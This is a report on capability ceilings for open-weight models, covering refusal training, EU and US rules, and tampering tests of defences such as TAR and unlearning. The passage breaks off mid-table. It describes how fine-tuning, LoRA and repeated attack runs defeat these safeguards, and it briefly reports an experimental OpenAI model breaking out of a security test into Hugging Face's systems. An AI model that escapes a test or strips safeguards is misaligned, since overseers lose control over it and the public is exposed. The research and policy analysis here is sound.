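# Capability Ceilings for Open-Weight AI Models, Measured After Fine-Tuning and Tampering

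## Open weights, refusal training and two kinds of rule

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A capability ceiling is a limit on how well a model may perform on tests of a hazardous ability, such as answering questions about the biology of dangerous pathogens. Ceilings are harder to enforce on open-weight models than on models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company can keep a hosted model under a ceiling partly by training it to refuse certain requests and partly by monitoring users. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, and a little retraining is often enough to remove the refusals. Anyone who writes rules for open-weight models, as the European Union has in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, therefore has to decide whether a ceiling applies to the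 model the developer released or to versions that others have retrained.

### Where knowledge comes from, and where refusals come from

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its predictions. Small models have billions of weights and the largest have trillions. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

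In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. An algorithm measures the error in the predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is called a training step. Predicting the next word of a virology paper well requires some virology, so the weights come to encode it without anyone entering facts by hand.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, by the same mechanism as the original training but on a much smaller, chosen set of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built research models with 6.9 billion parameters each to study hazardous biology knowledge. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more with extra weight on instructional and specialised material. When they later fine-tuned these models on biology papers, each step used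 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens, and the whole run used 305 million. That is roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model benefits from all the earlier training without paying for it.

Developers also fine-tune their own models. A newly pretrained model only continues text, so the developer trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Refusal training is part of this later stage. The developer shows the model hazardous requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests by itself. This does not require removing the underlying facts from the model. The training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses when a request looks a certain way, and once it refuses, there is no further pressure to change whatever encodes its knowledge of subjects such as virology.

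Jain and colleagues wrote more generally in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. They said it usually adds a thin "wrapper", and a small amount of further fine-tuning on a relevant task can revive the capabilities underneath. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work on those 6.9-billion-parameter models, distinguishes between suppressing a model's knowledge and never giving it that knowledge. A model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request.

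A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may be able to answer it fully or not at all, and the refusal doesn't show which. Government testers face this problem too. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it was compared with. CAISI added that people can remove refusal behaviour from open-weight models entirely, so its figures are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. It ran all its tests, including those of raw capability, with each model's trained refusals still in place, so the results describe GLM-5.2 as Z.ai shipped it.

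### What publication changes

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor traffic, run separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, ban abusive users, patch weaknesses when someone finds them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that a developer permanently loses these measures when it releases the weights. Copies then run on private machines that nobody else can see into. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, and AISI describes the most common of these, refusal training, as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

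A developer can do little to limit a model's abilities once its weights are public, as a recent release shows. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did so by cutting hacking data. But according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The weights of Kimi K3 were already public, and changing its successor does not affect them. If Moonshot cut the data only from the later round of training, the new weights probably also retain whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining.

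People often call such models "open source". Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Scientific American, September 2026) that this is imprecise, because the developers usually withhold the training data and code. Mozilla, a software company that campaigns for openness, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The distinction matters for enforcement because outsiders can examine the finished weights as closely as they like but mostly cannot examine the text used to train them.

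Several benefits of openness come from the same features that worry regulators. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send no data to a supplier. Because released weights can't be recalled, nobody can change the model under its users or take it away. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to weights. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster works under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Mozilla also describes a model small enough to run on a phone, which East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

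Refusals can also hinder people investigating an attack. Hall gives an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

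### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

A capability ceiling on open-weight models matters in practice because these models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a general index of AI performance by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

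The gap does not appear to be closing steadily on this measure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights appeared. However, the capabilities of a model two or three months behind the leader have changed.

The lag is longer for hacking. AISI estimated it at four to seven months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model in Epoch's results at the time, GLM-5.3, still scored below two closed models from April.

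These figures could err in either direction. Index scores may overstate the ability of open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch gave six AI models real tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance from the models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The estimates also cover only general ability or hacking. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so there is no comparable figure for biology, the subject of most research on ceilings. Still, a rule-maker would be unwise to assume that a downloadable model will take more than about half a year to cross a threshold after a closed model does.

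### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

A capability ceiling has to be set as a score on a test. A test made of real weapons questions would itself be a hazard, so researchers use a proxy benchmark, a set of less dangerous questions whose answers indicate hazardous knowledge. The usual one in biology is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has about 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. One question is which of several viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. This is textbook material for gene therapy. Researchers who use the benchmark assume that a model without this background knowledge also lacks the more dangerous knowledge that builds on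 it.

Random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The question writers evidently took more care over the correct options than the wrong ones.

This is a serious flaw in anything that might serve as a legal threshold. A ceiling of 40% on the original questions would ban a ten-line program that contains no biology. The flaw also makes research results harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models only until they reached 50% on the public benchmark, four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer, so a raw score near 50% is weak evidence of how much virology a model has learned. A safeguard could lower the score by disrupting the model's test-taking technique, and retraining could raise it again by restoring that technique, without any change in the model's knowledge of biology.

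The researchers dealt with this by making two cleaner versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions and removed every item that all three still got right. That cut more than a quarter of the benchmark, leaving 868 questions. For the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length. They dropped items that make no sense in that form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076 questions. The second version is harder because the model never sees the options together and cannot compare them.

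O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio covers factual knowledge, and that real misuse might depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools over many steps. Neither version tests whether a model could help somebody do anything. A low score on a cleaned-up version is decent evidence that a model lacks certain facts, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

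### Two kinds of rule

A regulator who wants to reduce hazardous knowledge in public models can write the rule in two ways. The first, an outcome standard, sets the result and leaves the method to the developer. For example, the rule could ban publishing any model that answers more than 35% of the 868 cleaned-up WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The developer could try to meet this limit by removing biology papers from the training data, erasing the knowledge after training, or using a technique not yet invented.

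A filtering requirement prescribes the method. For example, it might require the developer to screen every document for hazardous biology before pretraining and leave out what the screen catches. A developer who does the screening properly has complied, however well the finished model can answer questions about hazardous biology.

A developer can comply with either rule without achieving its purpose. A filter lets some documents through, and a model might learn enough from them to score above the level the regulator had in mind. Under an outcome standard, refusal training may be enough to pass if the test takes the model as released. A model that refuses to answer scores as low as one that doesn't know the answer, but only until somebody removes the refusals.

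The first question is whether the ceiling must hold after tampering, meaning any change to a released model's weights or internal activity that alters what it can or will do. A rule that covers only the unmodified model would miss the main worry, which is people who modify it. A rule that covers tampering has to specify how much, because a person with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything. EleutherAI does not expect a model trained with its own filtering method to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and hopes only that the model will resist people who have little data. No capable model could meet a ceiling that lacked a stated tampering budget (the compute, data, money and skill that the test allows the attacker).

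A rule requiring data filtering may be harder to enforce than a capability ceiling, even though filtering resisted retraining far better than the safeguards that developers add after pretraining in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. Anyone can download published weights, retrain them within a set budget and test them, though the result will depend on the tester's skill and on the quality of benchmarks like WMDP-Bio. To find out whether a developer filtered its data, an inspector has to see the data or trust the developer's account of it. Several large developers already say that they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had disclosed precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

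## What present rules ask of a model after fine-tuning

No law in the European Union, California or New York sets a numerical ceiling on a model's hazardous knowledge. The EU comes closest with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models set their own capability thresholds and must use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, but the chapter does not specify how large an attack the safeguards must withstand. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk.

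### Which open-weight models the European rules cover

The Code explains how to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", which under the Code include helping people make biological or chemical weapons. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found the Act relatively vague about how to do this. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the Code to fill in the details.

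A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues built took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold, based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model of that size could contain a good deal of dangerous biological knowledge, and its developer would still have no duties under the chapter unless the Commission used its separate power to designate the model. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and they asked the Commission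 to keep the threshold up to date.

Publishing the weights does not take a model out of this class. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act's open-source exemption means that developers of free and open-source models need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model does not qualify if its licence bars commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

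The EU's rules also apply to developers outside the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market if people in the EU can download it, and the developer, not the repository, has the duties. A Chinese company that uploads a large enough model to Hugging Face therefore has the same duties as a company in Paris. It can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use, in which case anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the duties instead.

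A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is weaker than the compute figure suggests, but not by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards count only towards managing it. This presumably applies to data filtering as well as refusals, because the Code lists both as mitigations.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests that regulators may in practice expect non-signatories to meet comparable standards. In July 2025 CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral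 AI and Anthropic had voiced support. The Commission's guidelines reserve a "presumption of conformity" with the Act for formal technical standards that do not yet exist, although CSET wrote that signatories enjoy it. A signatory gets a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and perhaps a smaller fine if it breaks the rules.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, request that a developer add safeguards or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights.

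### Developers set their own ceilings

Measure 4.1 of the chapter contains the nearest equivalent to a capability ceiling. Signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for three other risks named in the chapter. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. A company could, for example, start a tier at a score of 35% on the 868 cleaned-up WMDP-Bio questions.

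The company could equally choose 60%, or a different test. It has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but the chapter contains no figures of its own. CSET sees some protection in the requirement to set the tiers in advance, which stops a company from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a launch. That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a signatory may revise its framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why it made the change and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

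When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, and people who circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. If refusal training is the only safeguard on an open-weight model, someone is almost certain to get around it or remove it. The margin would then have to cover the whole difference between what the model does with its refusals and what it can do without them. Each signatory's report on a model must describe that difference anyway, by comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

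Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. A company that publishes weights can make this decision only before release, so it has to take later fine-tuning methods into account.

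Whether the ceiling covers a copy whose refusals somebody has removed depends partly on what counts as the "model". In the chapter's glossary, the term generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including versions of the most advanced model with few or no safeguards. A copy without refusals seems to fit. But the drafters may have had in mind only the "helpful-only" versions that many companies make for testing, which follow instructions without declining any. The glossary is unclear on whether a version made by someone outside the company also counts.

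The broad definition also has an exception. When a signatory compares two models, "model" means a single version of each. The signatory can skip independent outside evaluation if this comparison shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must know of no difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The second condition is important when comparing a hosted model with an open-weight one, because models with equal scores can have very different safeguards.

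### What counts as a robust safeguard

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting past refusals with cleverly worded requests, without changing the weights. The developer must also take into account how it releases the model, so the same refusal training could be adequate on a company's own servers, where nobody outside can retrain the model, but inadequate for a model that people can download.

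This is an outcome standard. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard only as examples. Some, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, do not work on downloaded copies. Staged access (the chapter's example is keeping the weights private at first) only postpones the problem.

Data filtering comes first in the list. The chapter's example is data that might give a model undesirable propensities, or tendencies, such as written-out reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer. The list doesn't mention filtering to limit what a model is able to do, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they removed biology papers. The wording is loose enough to include it, and one of the chapter's opening principles encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming a model's usefulness in medicine. Even so, no signatory has to filter anything. A company could comply without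 filtering if it made refusals survive fine-tuning, and filtering badly would not be enough to comply.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards, including under fine-tuning attacks. How thorough the test must be depends on how much the company's case for release relies on the safeguard. If a company argues that its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, it has to test those refusals thoroughly. If it instead assumes that someone will remove the refusals, and argues that the model lacks the biology knowledge to be dangerous, it could test the refusals lightly but would need strong evidence that the model lacks that knowledge.

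Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the work evaluators do to bring out the most a model can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques, including fine-tuning, and must reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during a test. At a minimum, their evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. If a plausible bioterrorist could fine-tune the model on virology papers, the company's evaluators must be able to do the same.

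Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower the scores. They should have adequate time too, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 would probably fall short of these provisions because it left the trained refusals in place even in tests of raw capability.

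### An attacker without a budget

None of these clauses specifies how much compute, data, money or skill the fine-tuning attacker has. Appendix 3.2 refers to the misuse actors in risk scenarios that the company writes itself. One company might imagine an amateur with a rented computer and a few hundred documents, while another imagines a funded group with a biologist, a machine-learning engineer and several months. Both could claim to have matched the relevant attacker, although they would have run very different tests. The AI Office can object that a scenario is unrealistic, but the text contains no figure it can hold the company to.

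"Sufficiently robust" has no defined threshold either. Suppose a safeguard raises the cost of restoring a hazardous ability from €100 to €10,000. Many people who could carry out an attack could still afford that, so two competent assessors could read Measure 5.1 and disagree about whether the safeguard passes.

The chapter's provisions on theft do put numbers on a different attacker, hostile outsiders who are not working for a state. They are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months on one operation with up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A signatory must include such outsiders among those its security has to keep out.

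The duty to protect the weights ends when the developer publishes them, and it does not apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model already available. The Code defines an attacker's resources only for this duty, so it does not define the resources of the people who can retrain the model after release. There is no obvious reason to assume they are weaker. A group with €1 million could spend all of it on data, computing power and expertise, since it would no longer have to break in.

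### When the person who retrains a model becomes responsible

The Code places duties on the original developer, but the AI Act can also place them on a downstream modifier, meaning someone else who changes the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the model's legal provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this figure and presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without extra regulation.

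Adversarial fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold here. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers, they used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Compute is proportional to tokens for a model of a given size, so they would have needed a run about 600 times as long to reach the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Even a model that used a trillion parameters per token would need only about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train on the same 305 million tokens of biology, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

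This fits poorly with the principle behind the threshold, because a short fine-tuning run that removes refusals could change a model's systemic risk considerably while using almost no compute. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and allow for case-by-case judgement, so the Commission could in theory treat someone who does this as a provider. They also acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uploads the result will almost certainly not become its provider under the guidelines. Other laws may still apply to how that person uses it.

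The Commission holds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter the systemic risk. This suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and is responsible for them. The Commission's guidelines do not state this, but it fits the Code's requirement that developers test their own safeguards against fine-tuning.

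Modifiers rarely pass the threshold with a systemic-risk model, but when one does, the guidelines presume that the new version also has systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The rule is simpler for developers who retrain their own models. Anything they do to a model after the main pretraining run, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made by training Kimi K3 further, would therefore count as a later stage of the same model. If that model has systemic risk, Moonshot must keep assessing and reducing that risk, and releasing the K3.1 Pro weights does not end this duty for the K3 weights.

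### American laws and guidance

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer's own fine-tuning counts towards that total. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

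Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. As in the EU, they choose the thresholds themselves. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require safeguards to withstand fine-tuning. A company that promised in its framework to test its models after adversarial fine-tuning would have to do so, but it is free not to make that promise. The framework's security provisions cover only unreleased weights.

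SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This could matter for fine-tuning on published papers, since a developer might argue that the retrained model only repeats what is in them. The argument would be weaker if the model combined scattered findings into expert guidance that no single source offers.

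New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how legislators rewrote the act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely. The original version banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The rewrite removed both provisions and a requirement for annual independent audits. The ban might have given regulators a way to challenge the release of open weights whose safeguards were easy to remove. The amended law gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements, so the state could still ask for the results of tampering tests.

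Someone who retrains a downloaded model probably has no duties under either state's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same exclusion for public information as SB 53. Both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A retrained copy may still be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run, but the person who retrained it used only a tiny part of that compute.

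Lawyers are more cautious about larger modifications. Cooley advises anyone who fine-tunes or retrains frontier models to check whether the law applies to their company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but its list of exempt activities does not mention retraining.

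Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the requirement covers only large companies, it does not apply to an individual or small group that retrains a downloaded model.

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It advises developers to consider, before they publish weights, that others may fine-tune away the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. It therefore treats altered versions as part of the risk the original developer should weigh.

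In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the American bill that dealt most directly with fine-tuned models. It would have applied to "covered models" and their "derivatives", which included fine-tuned copies. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused critical harm, and to explain how their tests assessed the risks of later modification. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. The operations threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶, close to the one-third threshold that the European Commission later set.

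After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to develop a new framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 followed in 2025 and has no category for derivative models.

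## How tampering tests work and how refusals and unlearning fare in them

A tampering test measures a hazardous ability in a safeguarded model before and after testers alter the model within a set budget. The EU's Code leaves most of the test's design to the developer, and small design choices can reverse the result. Several research groups have tested a defence called TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). In some of their tests it looks strong, in others it fails almost completely, and in a few it holds only because it has badly damaged the model.

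### What the testers have to decide

Most tests use small models because testers have to retrain each one many times. The choice of model can affect the conclusion. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that post-training made Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models slightly easier.

Testers also have to set the tampering budget. Researchers usually count it in training steps, but a step can use one example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues compared earlier studies and found that one ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while another ran up to 500 steps with as many as 128 per step. The second may have processed about twenty times as many examples.

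The number of steps is also a poor measure of what an attack costs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable data is much of an obstacle. Lack of skill may not remain an obstacle for long. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a model can help with the engineering, a safeguard mostly adds to the attacker's costs. The budget should also include the number of attempts, because someone with the weights can start again from a fresh copy whenever a run fails.

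Tests also differ in how they change the model. Most use fine-tuning, either of all the weights or through LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Testers can fine-tune on hazardous text, or on harmless text to see whether ordinary adaptation breaks the safeguard. They can also delete some of the weights, merge the model with another, or alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. Casper and colleagues found that research has concentrated on fine-tuning and that no testing framework covers the full range of changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change the weights, because manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources.

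Tampering tests may measure a model's willingness to answer or its knowledge. Refusal tests pose harmful requests and score the replies, while knowledge tests use benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio. A model can be willing to answer everything and know very little, so a high compliance score on a refusal test does not show that the model would exceed a capability ceiling.

Testers also need to check that the altered model still works. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful-looking version of each model without this check, some of the versions they found were badly damaged. One version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but probably couldn't have helped anyone much. The researchers therefore counted an attack only if the general score fell by no more than a tenth. Defences need the same check, because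 a model that can no longer answer any questions will also fail those about pathogens.

Finally, the testers need a rule for declaring failure. If tampering raises a model's WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 36%, the safeguard fails under a rule that allows a rise of at most five points but passes under one that sets a ceiling of 40%. The testers also have to decide whether to count the average attack or the most successful one. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point to the way testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows what the testers tried but has no guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

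### How TAR passed and failed

TAR first disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks recover less of the hazardous capability. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. According to Qi and colleagues, the full claim was resistance to up to 5,000 steps, after tests against 28 "adversaries".

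Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the released model with the original code. In the original study, two of these had left the model's WMDP-Bio score near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, with only random variation between runs. The original scores fell within the range of their results. But the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard, so an attacker could have beaten the defence by trying a few more times.

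The original study also averaged its results over all 28 adversaries, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same body of text. It reported that the only two adversaries that used LoRA both defeated the defense. Those two made up 7% of the average, but an attacker who knew about them would have no reason to use anything else.

Even the way testers asked the questions affected scores. An early release of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, which checks only which answer letter the model rates most likely. When Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat format and read its full replies, it scored above 45% without any retraining. A later release fixed this problem but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

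*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for TAR, whose score rose only from 28% to 36% under the paper's strongest attack. However, the paper's fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps, while those that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for 1,000. The TAR model was also barely usable, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test on which the original model scored 7.8.

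Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tried to build this trade-off into the score. They tested models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, because a model that resists for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. At each point they multiplied the model's general ability by the share of hazardous questions it got wrong, then added up the results. TAR came last of eleven models despite a safety score of 0.917 out of 1, which implies that it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would have got 25%, so the model was presumably often failing to give a usable answer.

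A combined score like this is useful for comparing defences but would not work well as a ceiling. The top-ranked model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, had no special defence against tampering. A regulator enforcing a ceiling would need to know the highest hazardous-capability score that a working version of the model reached, which a combined score does not show.

### Why a failed test proves more than a passed one

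Testers who restore a hazardous ability prove that it can be done within their budget, but if they fail, another attempt might still succeed. The highest score they reach is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. For example, if testers alter a model in twenty ways and the highest score is 33%, the model passes under a ceiling of 35%, even though a twenty-first attempt might reach 60%.

Che and colleagues argue that tests using only prompts give a lower bound on what a model can do, because they can never cover every possible prompt. They see tampering as a way to raise that bound. They tested 65 versions of a model from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. In 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. AISI then tried attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning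 did at least as well in 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning may give a cautious estimate of what clever prompts could bring out, even for a model whose weights stay private.

Che and colleagues borrow the idea of a safety margin from engineers, who design buildings to bear several times their expected load. A fine-tuning test doesn't give an open-weight model that margin, because attackers are already expected to fine-tune it. Testers would have to fine-tune the model more than they expect attackers to, with more attempts or a larger budget.

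Few developers publish results from tampering tests. Casper and colleagues found none in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and the only pre-release test they knew of was OpenAI's, for gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from developers' public statements, and added that Meta's evaluations of its Llama models generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities.

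### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress or remove knowledge the model already has. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, aims to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous subjects. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to those it produced before, while the activations for harmless text stay much the same.

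Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions that the best version from each method answered correctly, and that version's conversation score.

| Method | Before any attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
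| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
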